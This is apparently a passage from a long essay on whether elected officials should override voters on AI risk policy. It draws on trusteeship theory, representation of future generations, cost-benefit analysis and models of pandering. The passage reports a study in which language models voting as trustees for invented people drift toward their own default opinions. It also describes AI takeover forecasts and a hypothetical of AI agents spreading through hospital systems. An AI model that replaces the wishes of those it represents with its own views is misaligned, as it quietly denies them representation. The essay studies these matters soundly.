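Trusteeship is also awkwardly tied to Burke, who believed that the mass of people could not govern themselves and needed a "natural aristocracy" to guide them, according to The Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation*. A modern trustee can drop that belief and claim only that a representative who has spent six weeks on the evidence knows more about a bill than voters who have not studied it. But knowing more about the bill does not entitle the representative to tell voters how much risk they ought to accept in their own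 lives.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that a catastrophe would also harm people who did not choose to risk it. If a district votes to let its AI company release a model that could help someone start a pandemic, any resulting pandemic would also kill people in other districts and countries. Blocking the release is no more paternalistic than enforcing a speed limit. Burke made this argument about the Catholics, and it may extend to people who are not yet born. But it only justifies protecting others from serious harm. Since nearly every policy affects others somehow, an official has to show that the danger to them is large and that overriding voters would reduce it.

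Burke's other reply, that voters will come to agree in five years, fails for most AI policy because when a policy prevents a catastrophe, voters see no event that would change their minds. If they later approve of the policy, they may simply have grown used to it. Supporters of any policy, including a bad one, can also predict that voters will someday be grateful for it.

### Language models as trustees

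A study of AI systems illustrates how a trustee's own values can enter a judgement about other people's interests. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), published by a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues asked how an AI system should represent a person. They compared two ways of having language models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans.

As a delegate, the model read a profile and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person. In one version, the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores after multiplying each by a weight that shrank with time, and counted the option with the higher total as the vote. In symbols, the total for an option is

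U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is 1, every period counts equally. When α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before it.

In an invented example, a policy scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 over six successive periods if it passes, and 60, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 50 if it doesn't. With α at 1, passing it wins by 340 to 310. With α at 0.5, it loses by about 108 to 80. The forecasts are identical, and the vote changes only because the second calculation gives less weight to the future. A trustee who picks that weight is making a value judgement, even if the forecasts come from experts.

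Fulay and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two sets of policies. Experts largely agree on the first set, which included vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, but not on the second, which included immigration and the minimum wage. The researchers also asked each model for its own view without mentioning a voter, and called that view the model's default.

On issues where experts agree, giving the long term more weight generally moved trustee votes closer to the consensus. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% under the delegate method to nearly 100%. The smallest OpenAI model was an exception overall, apparently because its answers on some issues depended on the wording. When there was no expert consensus, the votes moved towards the model's own default. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83%. Average support across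 the models for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

The change was much larger for Republican profiles than for Democratic ones. On the contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles agreed with the model's default 19% of the time under the delegate method and nearly 62% under the trustee method. For Democratic profiles, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, so voters who already agreed with the trustee lost little representation.

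A single effect may explain what looks like a trade-off between expertise and bias in these results. Every model's default matched the expert consensus on every policy where there was one. A model that voted for its own opinion would therefore seem wise on those policies and biased on the ones without a consensus. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test policies on which experts agree and a model's default is wrong, and see whether reasoning about voters' interests corrects it.

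The study proves very little about elected officials. A language model wrote the voters' profiles, so nobody could check whether the delegate votes matched what real people wanted or whether the trustee votes served them. The models didn't face re-election or debate colleagues, and none of the policies concerned AI risk. However, the study gives a clear example of something that could also happen to a person. When the evidence runs out, an official trying to judge what is best for voters can fall back on what they already thought. Voters would find this hard to detect in decisions about catastrophic AI risk, because there is no expert consensus to compare with the official's answer.

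### Emergencies

The argument from catastrophe has no built-in limit. Suppose an official values the loss of civilisation at $1,000 trillion. A measure that lowers the chance of that loss by one in a million is worth $1 billion, and one that lowers it by one in a thousand is worth $1 trillion. If the assumed loss is large enough, postponing an election or jailing a few researchers might seem minor by comparison.

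An official cannot justify overriding voters simply by saying that an emergency requires it, because the dispute is usually about whether the emergency is real. A promise to use the powers responsibly is also not enough, because even an official who keeps it will pass the powers to a successor. Unlimited authority over AI granted to a cautious president, for example, could later belong to a president who calls the danger a hoax.

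The case for overriding voters rests on keeping the chance to correct a mistake. A better reply is that unchecked power also threatens that chance, because a ruler who controls the most capable AI systems and need not face an election might be impossible to remove. An official who wants dangerous models tested before release because the harm could be irreversible therefore has the same reason to oppose giving anyone permanent emergency powers.

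This limits the argument, but someone who thinks extinction is both close and likely could still say that the risk of tyranny is worth taking. That view is hard to refute by comparing the two risks, because nobody has good estimates of either. This is one reason to set rules in advance, before anyone is frightened into weighing the risks hastily.

### Conditions for a legitimate override

The arguments on both sides suggest five conditions.

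1. **Public reasons.** The official publishes the evidence, explains how the policy serves voters' interests or protects other people, and answers objections.
2. **Prior authority.** Before the election, voters knew that the official would use their own judgement on this kind of question.
3. **Reversibility.** A later majority can end the policy and recover most of what it cost.
4. **A time limit.** The policy expires unless legislators vote in public to renew it.
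5. **An early chance to reject it.** Voters get an election or a referendum while ending the policy would still make a difference.

Voters should be able to challenge an official's reasons for overriding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mansbridge's distinction between narrative accountability, in which a representative only explains, and deliberative accountability, in which both sides ask and answer questions. A US Supreme Court opinion is an example of narrative accountability. An official who overrides voters owes them deliberative accountability, because their questions may reveal that the dispute is about values. If so, and nobody else is in danger, the official should defer to the voters.

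Prior authority and the chance to reject a policy can partly make up for each other. Andeweg and Thomassen distinguish control before a decision, when voters approve a plan, from control afterwards, when they judge what an official did. Control beforehand works only if people can predict what the legislature will face, which they often can't with AI. Voters' later chance to say no then has to carry more of the weight. (Whether elections can really enforce any of this is a separate problem.)

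A safety policy that the next legislature can repeal may not last long enough to protect anybody, so people who worry about the distant future have some reason to want rules that are hard to undo. But a policy that most voters oppose is the worst kind to entrench. If voters come to support it, they can entrench it later through the usual constitutional process.

A time limit on an official's power is stronger when other people must vote to extend it than when the official can extend it alone. In 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran. American law ends such emergencies after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents kept renewing this one for more than four decades.

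The conditions also apply to officials who block safety measures that voters want. Speaker Johnson gave public reasons for refusing to take up AI legislation, and an election followed within two months. But voters had no recorded vote to judge members by, which made it harder to reject the decision at that election.

### Incident reporting, a pause and secret powers

An official might, for example, support any of three policies against voters' wishes. The first would make AI developers report serious safety incidents to the government. The second would stop all work on models more capable than today's for two years. The third would let the president take control of any AI system in an emergency, under an order the public doesn't know about.

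| Condition | Incident reporting | Two-year pause | Secret emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Easy to give | Possible, but much of the dispute is about values | Missing |
| Prior authority | A general promise to use judgement is enough | Voters should have heard about a pause | Impossible to show |
| Reversibility | High | Partial | Doubtful |
| Time limit | A review after a few years would do | Included | None that voters can check |
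| Early chance to reject it | The next election | May come too late | None |

An official can easily justify supporting incident reporting against voters' wishes. It takes companies some staff time and may embarrass them, but a legislature can easily repeal it. Most voters would probably support it anyway, so officials would have to override them mainly in districts with a large AI company. California's SB 53 already requires incident reporting.

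The policy also helps settle the dispute that made an override necessary. If three years of reports contain nothing serious, sceptical voters will have better grounds for their doubts. This benefit depends on publishing the reports. If only officials see them, the law will widen the gap in knowledge between officials and voters and give officials another reason to say they know best. A government can withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish the number and severity of incidents.

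A two-year pause is much harder to justify than the testing bill. If the pause cost $200 billion a year and a catastrophe is valued at $10 trillion, it would have to lower the total chance of catastrophe by at least 4 percentage points to be worth the $400 billion. The testing bill needs a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points each year. A pause may also just delay the danger by two years if researchers learn nothing about controlling AI in that time.

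Many voters could accept an official's estimate of the danger and still think a pause would sacrifice too much, so the dispute is partly about values. Some of the losses might also be permanent, as when patients die waiting for a treatment or another country takes the lead. An official would therefore need clearer authority than a general promise to think independently. They would have that authority if, as a candidate, they had told voters under what circumstances they might support a pause.

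Even with the two-year limit, voters might have little chance to stop a pause. If it began in January 2027, the next US congressional election would come in November 2028, after 22 of its 24 months. Voters could then punish the people responsible, but the pause would be nearly over. Legislators could improve the policy by starting with a six-month pause and requiring fresh evidence and a recorded vote for each extension. They could also begin a longer pause closer to an election. Without prior authority or changes like these, an official who favours a pause has good reason to campaign for it but only a weak claim to impose it.

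An official should not use secret emergency powers to override voters, even if the official is right about the danger. Voters can't question reasons they never hear or reject a power they don't know exists. If other officials can't find out about an order issued under these powers, they can't check whether it targeted a dangerous model or a political opponent.

Supporters might reply that publicity can be dangerous, because an order that explains how an AI system could help make a weapon might teach someone to make it. This is a fair reason to keep technical details secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the power's existence. Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill, for example, would create an emergency power through a public law. Voters could see who may use it and campaign for its repeal, even if they never learned exactly what a particular model had done.

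An official may also have only hours to respond to a danger that lawmakers did not foresee. Suppose a company's AI agents are spreading through hospital computers and the president, without consulting anyone first, orders the company to shut them down. The order could still meet most of the conditions afterwards. It could lapse after three days unless Congress extended it, a court could review it at once, and the president could explain it in public as soon as the agents had stopped. If Congress then refused an extension, the president would have to let the company switch the agents back on, even while still believing they were dangerous.

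## Can officials act as trustees for people who are not yet born?

An official who overrides voters to protect other people has a stronger case than one who does it for the voters' own good. Many of the people AI policy will affect are not yet born and have no vote on it. In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) used the term "presentism" for the resulting bias in democratic law towards present over future generations.

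Thompson traced presentism to four sources. First, people naturally care more about what is near than about what is distant, and a government that responds to them turns that preference into law. Second, defenders of democracy have long argued that the people who feel a law's effects are the best judges of it, which leaves out anyone who will feel them later. Third, officials hold power for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones prefer policies that produce results before they leave office. Fourth, older voters are numerous, and laws tend to favour them. Thompson's example is Social Security, which taxes younger people for pensions they can't expect to receive in the same proportion.

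All four would work against the testing bill if its benefits lay decades away. Customers would notice a delayed product this year, and their representative would hear about it from them. The representative would face re-election long before anyone knew whether the tests had mattered. A 75-year-old voter also has more to lose from a late medicine than a 20-year-old does, and less to lose from a disaster in 2070.

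Thompson saw some good in presentism, because it makes democracies reluctant to sacrifice living people for a distant utopia. He distinguished it from ordinary short-sightedness. When voters imprudently ignore a danger that will hit them in ten years, an official can appeal to their own interests. An official can't make that appeal about a danger that will arrive in 2150, because it will fall on other people.

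Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations* reports that democracies provide better for future people than autocracies do in preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children. Democracy also correlates strongly with countries' scores on the Intergenerational Solidarity Index. Democracies tend to be richer, which may explain part of the difference, and none of those three policy areas involves rare disasters. Even so, these findings don't support suspending elections for the sake of future generations.

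### Why caring about grandchildren is not enough

Generations overlap, and voters care about their children and grandchildren, so one might expect concern for the future to pass down the line without any special effort. Thompson replied that these ties weaken with distance, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more later. He also rejected the idea that later generations will be rich enough to take care of themselves. They will probably inherit better technology, but that doesn't make up for harm they cannot reverse. (Wealth would be little comfort to people who had lost control of the machines producing it.)

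Theories of justice seem more promising. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they were or which generation they belonged to. Unless they cared about their descendants, they would have no reason to require each generation to save for the next. Whichever generation they belonged to, their rule could not change what earlier generations had saved, so they would give something up and gain nothing. Rawls later required them to choose a rule that they would want all previous generations to have followed. Thompson thought this was a good starting point, but noted that it had moved far from self-interest and begun to resemble trusteeship.

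Policies also affect who gets born, which creates a difficulty that philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose lax AI regulation changes which companies grow, where people move for work and whom they marry. After a few generations, the population consists of different people than it would have under strict regulation. If they inherit a world that AI systems control, they can't easily complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Many philosophers think this problem has a solution. One proposal is to give rights to future people as a class, whoever they turn out to be.

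Utilitarians, who want to produce the most welfare overall, can avoid the problem because they don't need to identify a victim. But Thompson thought that an abstract total of welfare would motivate few voters. Some versions of utilitarianism also imply that the population should keep growing even if everyone's life gets much worse.

Thompson's more basic reason for looking elsewhere was that people disagree about justice and welfare, and democrats believe that citizens should have a say in the laws that bind them even when their views on these matters are wrong. If that holds for living citizens, it should also hold for future ones.

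### Protecting later citizens' power to decide

Under Thompson's alternative, democratic trusteeship, the present generation is a trustee of the democratic process and should try to ensure that later citizens have "competent control" over their collective decisions. Thompson considers a majority competent when it can reach a settled and adequately informed judgement, which requires working political and social institutions.

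The modest version of the principle requires each generation to leave later citizens at least as much capacity to decide as it has. The demanding version requires it to give them as much control as it can without losing any of its own. Thompson didn't choose between them.

Thompson's trustee has a narrower job than Burke's. A Burkean trustee for the year 2100 would have to judge what people will need then, including whether they will want national parks, while Thompson's only has to know that they will need some way of deciding. Not knowing what future people will want then becomes a reason to protect their ability to choose, though it is usually a reason to leave them out.

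Loss of human control over AI would destroy that ability directly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, described an AI takeover in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Citizens might still hold elections, but the winners couldn't carry out what voters had chosen.

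By contrast, if the testing bill slowed growth and left people 5% poorer in 2060 than they would otherwise have been, they could still decide how to spend their money and could repeal the bill. Thompson's principle therefore gives an official a reason to accept slower growth in exchange for keeping control, but it doesn't determine how much growth to give up. Many technologies carry some tiny chance of undermining democracy, and an official who tried to eliminate every such chance would have to forbid many of them.

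The principle fits some catastrophes poorly. A pandemic that killed ten million people might leave later citizens with as much control as before. The principle also fits extinction poorly, because Thompson assumed that future citizens would have a democratic state to belong to, and if nobody exists, nobody has lost control. An official needs some other reason to prevent extinction, and an obvious one is to protect the people already alive.

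The principle also limits what officials may do for safety. A ban on superintelligence that no later majority could lift would take a decision away from future citizens, so a trustee could support it only if those citizens would otherwise lose the ability to govern themselves competently. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would also take a decision away from them.

Thompson's principle lends some support even to Trump's argument about a race with China. If a rival government could use superintelligence to dominate other countries, falling behind might also deprive future Americans of self-government. Two officials who accept the principle could therefore vote differently on the testing bill, depending on which danger to self-government they think is larger.

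### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Burke's constituents in Bristol could vote him out, but people born in 2100 can't authorise a representative today or remove one. Their wishes are unknown, and they will presumably disagree with one another, as living people do. According to Philosophy News, the political theorist Anja Karnein worries that those who claim to represent future people may use them to advance their own agendas, because future people can't contradict anyone.

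Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opens with a foreword "by" Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks today's decision-makers for being bold and tells them, "Because of you, Cymru [Wales] is top of the world." The device is harmless, but the office invented both her gratitude and the reason for it. An AI company could as easily invent a child who is angry that cautious regulators delayed the cure for her illness.

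Some defenders of such representation reply that a representative needs recognition only from the relevant audience, such as a court. Others think that young people can stand in for the unborn because they share some interests, or that an independent expert can do so by acting as future people would. Thompson thought that an office with a clear duty to future citizens could change how its holder behaves, as professional roles often do, even though nobody from the future can enforce the duty. Recognition by an audience and a sense of duty are weak answers to Karnein's worry, since a representative can have a sympathetic audience and feel bound by duty while still deceiving themselves.

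In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) started from the view that a person represents a group only if its members accept that person's claim to represent them. Future people can't do that, so Byskov and Hyams proposed asking whom we could reasonably expect them to accept if they could. They compared this with a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient and must ask what the patient would have agreed to.

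Byskov and Hyams admitted that anyone could claim to pass this test, so they added two requirements. Representatives must have experience similar to that of future people and must want to represent those people fairly. For climate policy, both requirements favour people who have already suffered from floods, heat or drought. They know what living with climate change is like, and psychological studies suggest that shared experience produces empathy, which makes people more willing to help. Without such experience, sincere motives are hard to verify.

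One objection is that representatives chosen this way would sacrifice the living to the unborn. Byskov and Hyams replied that representatives can argue for the unborn while the institution balances the interests of both groups, much as a lawyer argues for a client without deciding the case.

The test works less well for AI. People who lost their homes in the German floods of 2021 know something about the climate of 2080, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The people with the closest experience may be those who have lived under a government they could not remove. They would know what it is like to lose control over collective decisions, though not much about AI. Without shared experience, there is also no longer the evidence that was supposed to support the second requirement.

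Hypothetical acceptance by future people is more believable when their representative claims to know less about what they want. We can't say whether people in 2100 would approve of a two-year pause or prefer that we had grown rapidly. But whatever they want, most of them would presumably accept a representative who had tried to preserve their ability to choose it. An official who claims to know their views on the testing bill's danger threshold deserves much more suspicion.

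### Commissioners, assemblies and Thompson's tribunes

Reserving seats in the legislature might be the simplest way to represent future people. Thompson objected that any number of seats would be arbitrary and that living people would have to fill them. One proposal would give extra votes to members of environmental groups, which breaks the rule of equal votes. Another would give every citizen a second vote for representatives of the future, but the government would have to decide which candidates genuinely represented future people.

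Thompson preferred something closer to the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and could block laws to protect the common people. His modern trustees would be weaker. They could temporarily stop a law that seriously damaged future citizens' ability to govern themselves, but an independent court would review each challenge. They could also make governments publish "posterity impact statements" justifying any such damage. He offered these as speculative ideas and thought trustees were more likely to have too little power than too much.

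For AI, an impact statement might have to explain how a government would take back a task from an AI system it had come to depend on. This requirement seems useful even if the trustees could not stop anything.

Real institutions have mostly had to rely on persuasion.

| Institution | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | Comment on bills and ask for time to study them | Parliament did not replace the commissioner when his term ended in 2006 |
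| Hungary's commissioner for future generations, from 2008 | Investigate complaints and comment on bills | In 2012 the post became a deputy's job under a general ombudsman |
| Wales's commissioner, from 2016 | Advise public bodies, encourage good practice and monitor progress | The office survives and reports influence on several policies |
| British Columbia's citizens' assembly, 2004 | Recommend a new electoral system for a referendum | About 58% voted for the system in 2005, short of the required 60% |

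The Welsh law requires 55 public bodies to set long-term goals and work towards them. The First Minister appoints the commissioner, so the office's mandate depends on a living politician. *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, published by the commissioner's own office, Future Generations Wales, reports influence on education, transport, health and climate policy. The commissioner, Derek Walker, told the BBC he was "frustrated at progress", and auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

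Walker's work on AI shows the limits of the post. In November 2026 he asked the Welsh Government to pause approvals of new AI data centres until Wales had national guidance and safeguards, as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. He could not order a pause himself. Shipton (2026) reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that by 4 December a countryside charity was backing him and wanted the centres' combined environmental effects assessed first. A pause on those grounds might protect Welsh water and countryside but, like blocking a data centre in one American district, would do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

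Commissioners could be given more power, but that would make Karnein's worry more serious. Walker also wants a parliamentary Committee for the Future, citing Finland and Lithuania, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future generations don't have a vote*. Its members would at least answer to living voters. For AI, *Foundations for the Future* (2021) suggested a governance institution whose mandate outlasts election cycles. Such a body could keep testing models after a new government lost interest, but it could also keep defending a test that had stopped working.

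Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen at random from the public, avoid some of these problems. Thompson admired the one in British Columbia. By his account, nearly all its members became competent in a technical subject and focused on the long-term good of the province. An assembly on AI could hear from testers, companies and sceptics for months, and its members would not have to seek re-election or donations.

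But the assembly's members would still be living people, and inviting people at random doesn't make those who accept a random sample. Revel (2023), in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, reports that typically only 2–5% of those contacted are willing to take part. Organisers use quotas to correct for differences in characteristics such as age and education, but these would not necessarily correct for a stronger interest in AI. The assembly could therefore consist largely of people who were already unusually frightened of AI or excited about it.

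### Whether AI policy needs an argument about the unborn

An official may not have to speak for future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They contrast this with longtermism, the view that making the distant future go well should be a major concern.

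Shulman and Thornley think that one common longtermist argument would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice now could be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. Most citizens would reject this, so they conclude that a democratic government could not adopt or maintain such a policy.

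Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem. American agencies already value small reductions in the risk of death by what people are willing to pay for them or how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume the package would cost $400 billion and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

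Because the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth roughly $517 billion, still well above the cost.

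The weakest part of the calculation is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement, not a measurement. Shulman and Thornley consider it a low bar and think 0.5 more likely. The calculation also doesn't directly show that delaying AI models is worthwhile, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, mainly for research.

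The same method applies to the invented testing bill, which would cost $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over a decade. Counting only benefits to living Americans, the bill would break even if it lowered the decade's risk of a catastrophe that killed five billion people by about one in 5,000. The doubtful voters described earlier thought that testing lowered the risk by one in 10,000 each year, or roughly one in 1,000 over the decade, so they would now have good reason to support the bill. Their answer changes because this method puts the loss from such a catastrophe at about fifty times the invented $10 trillion. If the tests could prevent only a pandemic that killed ten million people worldwide, the same reduction in risk would be worth only about $1 billion to Americans, counting deaths alone, and the bill would not justify its cost.

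An official using cost-benefit analysis judges only how much the tests reduce the risk and takes the value of that reduction from citizens' own choices, much as the candidate described earlier let voters decide how much safety was worth. This differs from asking voters, since someone who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay has not voted for a safety law. But it lets the official explain the decision in terms of constituents' interests, which is what Pitkin required.

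Christiano's forecasts make the argument depend even less on the unborn. In the Toronto lectures he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he separately estimates a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it can be much higher than the chance that AI actually takes over.

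If Christiano is roughly right, nearly everyone who voted in November 2026 is personally at risk, including most voters in their eighties. An official who wants to act on his warning can justify it by the risk to these voters, without appealing to their descendants. Shulman and Thornley rely on a far lower estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. They calculate that prevention is still justified for the sake of people alive today, so the case for spending more does not depend on Christiano's dates. The dates matter more to whether an official has time to persuade voters before acting.

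Future people still matter to some decisions. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would help survivors rebuild civilisation but would do little for most people alive today. They think governments should fund these refuges to the extent that living citizens are willing to pay for them.

A harder case is a loss of control that benefits everyone who chooses it. Suppose a government gradually lets AI systems run hospitals, assess taxes and draft laws. The systems do this well, voters are pleased, and each step passes a cost-benefit test for people alive at the time. After fifty years, few officials understand how the work is done, and no elected government could take it back from the systems without the state collapsing. Thompson's trustee would object long before then and insist on keeping people trained to do the work, even though living voters would pay for skills they might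 never need.

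## Does the need for re-election make officials use their judgement or follow opinion?

An official who wants to keep people trained in work that AI systems already do well has to defend the expense at the next election. Some officials would fund the training anyway, while others would quietly drop it. Their choice depends partly on their character and partly on what voters reward.

Pandering means choosing the popular policy to win re-election while knowing another would serve voters better. Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of Governor Earl Warren of California, who faced a hard re-election fight in 1950. His opponent talked about Communist infiltration, and polls showed that the public was frightened. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for the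 University of California's teaching staff. According to Kenneth Shotts, a political economist at Stanford, Warren's later writings show he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little.

Warren set aside his own judgement and proposed the law to keep his job, whereas a delegate could have proposed it in good conscience, out of respect for voters' judgement.

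### Two decisions with an election in between

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole used a small mathematical model to work out when elections make officials pander. Much of the later work on the subject starts from that paper.

In the model, a government chooses between two options in each of two periods. Voters don't know which option is right for them, but they think one of them, the popular option, is right with probability p, which is more than a half. On a technical subject, p will be close to a half because voters are nearly guessing. It will be higher on a familiar subject or one that mostly concerns basic values.

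The official does know which option is right. With probability π, also more than a half, she is congruent, meaning she wants the same outcomes as the voters. Otherwise she wants the opposite of what they would choose if they knew the facts. Voters don't know which kind of official they have. They see only which option she picks in the first period, and then re-elect her or replace her with an untried challenger.

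She has two motives. One is her legacy, worth G to her, which she gets from personally making the decision she believes in. The other is holding office for its own sake, worth R in each period. If she follows her own preference now, she gets G. If she wins another term she gets G + R, because there is no election after the second period and she can then do as she likes. Writing β for how much she values the next term compared with this one, the ratio of the two is

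δ = β(G + R) / G

When δ is above 1, an official's desire to stay in office outweighs her desire to leave a legacy. If she cares about the next term exactly as much as this one, δ is above 1 whenever holding office has any value to her.

Now suppose that voters get no feedback before the election on whether the decision was right, and that every official does what she prefers. Let the probability that the popular option is right, p, be 0.55, and the probability that an official is congruent, π, be 0.6. A congruent official picks the popular option when it is right, which happens 33% of the time (0.6 × 0.55). A noncongruent one picks it when it is wrong, which happens 18% of the time (0.4 × 0.45). An official who chose the popular option is therefore congruent with probability 33/51, or about 65%, compared with 60% for a challenger. For an official who chose the unpopular option, the probability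 is about 55%. Sensible voters will therefore re-elect an official who chose the popular option and replace one who chose the unpopular option.

The official can make the same calculation. If δ is above 1, she picks the popular option whatever she knows, and so does everyone else in her position. Voters then learn nothing from her choice, so it is slightly puzzling that they would still punish anyone who defied them. Maskin and Tirole answer this by adding a tiny number of officials who care little about office and always follow their own preferences. Anyone who picks the unpopular option must be one of these officials and has a 55% probability of being congruent, so voters still do better with the challenger. In this model, congruent officials pander as readily as noncongruent ones, and pandering doesn't require voters to be foolish.

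Voters may be less strict than this. If the popular choice only raises her chance of re-election, she panders when δ times the increase is more than 1. With δ at 2, the increase has to be more than 50 percentage points.

### Referendum, politician or unaccountable official

Maskin and Tirole compare this politician with two alternatives. Voters could decide both questions themselves by referendum, or they could hand both to an official they can't remove. Maskin and Tirole call this official a judge, but say most of their argument applies equally to appointed bureaucrats with secure jobs. The table shows the expected number of right decisions out of two when π is 0.6, the politician strongly wants office and there is no feedback.

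| Who decides | Formula | Voters fairly well informed (p = 0.7) | Voters nearly guessing (p = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 2p | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| An elected politician | p + π | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| An unaccountable official | 2π | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The formulas come from the paper, but the figures are invented. The order reverses because the best choice depends on whether p or π is larger. Voters who decide for themselves are right with probability p, the chance that the popular option is right. An official who can ignore them is right with probability π, the chance that she is congruent (wants what voters want), since her knowledge doesn't help them if she wants something else. If p is 70% and π is 60%, voters should decide. If p is only 55%, the official should decide.

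The elected politician comes second in both cases because she follows voters before the election and her own preferences afterwards, which always puts her total halfway between the other two. Pandering can also improve the first decision. When p is 0.7, it raises the chance of a correct one from 60% to 70%, because it also restrains officials who would have used their knowledge against the public.

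Elections work better when officials care less about winning them. If δ is below 1, officials follow their own preferences, and voters can use the first decision to remove some of the noncongruent ones. The expected total for an elected politician is then π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)], or about 1.30 when p is 0.7 and 1.22 when p is 0.55. At 0.55, the elected politician does better than both alternatives, but only slightly better than the unaccountable official, because a single unpopular choice is weak evidence of whether an official is congruent.

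An official may also care less about re-election when a decision is very important, because more of her legacy depends on it. Suppose that G, R and β are all 1, so that δ is 2. If a decision offers three times the usual legacy, δ falls to two-thirds and the official follows her own preference. Maskin and Tirole give the example of whether to go to war. They conclude that politicians, rather than unaccountable officials, should usually make the most important decisions, although a referendum may be better still.

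### When voters find out in time

Voters may learn before the election whether an official's first decision was right. If they do, they re-elect officials who were right and dismiss those who were wrong. Maskin and Tirole show that when officials strongly want to stay in office, this feedback allows two alternatives to full pandering.

When δq is more than 1, even a noncongruent official makes the right decision, because following her own preference would gain her 1 but lose her δ with probability q. The first decision is then always right, and with π at 0.6 the expected total rises to 1.6, higher than any in the table. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because she is trying to please voters as they will be on election day. Burke said something similar when he told Bristol's voters that he looked to the opinions they would hold in five years, though he lost even though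 feedback on his Irish position arrived before the election.

When δq is less than 1, partial pandering is possible. Congruent officials do what is right, even when it is unpopular. Noncongruent officials follow their own preferences, except that they sometimes choose the popular option to win re-election when it is also the right one. With p at 0.55, this makes the first decision right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for an official who does not face re-election.

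Full pandering is still possible when δ(1 − 2q) is more than 1. If an official's δ is 2, she may pander fully when q, the chance of feedback, is below a quarter. She panders partially when q is between a quarter and a half, and does what is right when it is above a half. If her δ is 5, doing the right thing becomes possible once q reaches only a fifth, although full pandering also remains possible until q reaches two fifths. Greater ambition therefore makes an official behave worse when voters get no feedback, but may make her behave better when they get a little.

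Governments can raise q, the chance that voters learn whether an official decided well before they vote on re-election. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluation boards, such as the office that audits spending for Congress, which report on officials but leave the decisions to them. They think the evaluators shouldn't be elected, because they would then have their own reasons to pander. A body that tested AI models and published the results could do this for an AI safety law. It could show whether the tests catch dangerous models, but it would be much harder to show voters that the law had prevented a catastrophe.

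### Voters who look for competence

The officials in Maskin and Tirole's model differ in what they want. In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, officials instead differ in how much they know, and voters try to work out which ones are competent. This gives a well-meaning official a different reason to pander, because voters may see an unpopular decision as a mistake.

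An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose the popular policy is right 70% of the time. Competent officials always know which policy is right, less competent ones are right 80% of the time, and half of all officials are competent. If they all act on their information, competent officials choose the popular policy 70% of the time and the others 62% of the time. An official who chooses it then has a 53% chance of being competent, compared with 44% for one who chooses the unpopular policy. If voters later learn that she was right, that chance rises to 56% whichever policy she chose, and if they learn that she was wrong, it falls to zero.

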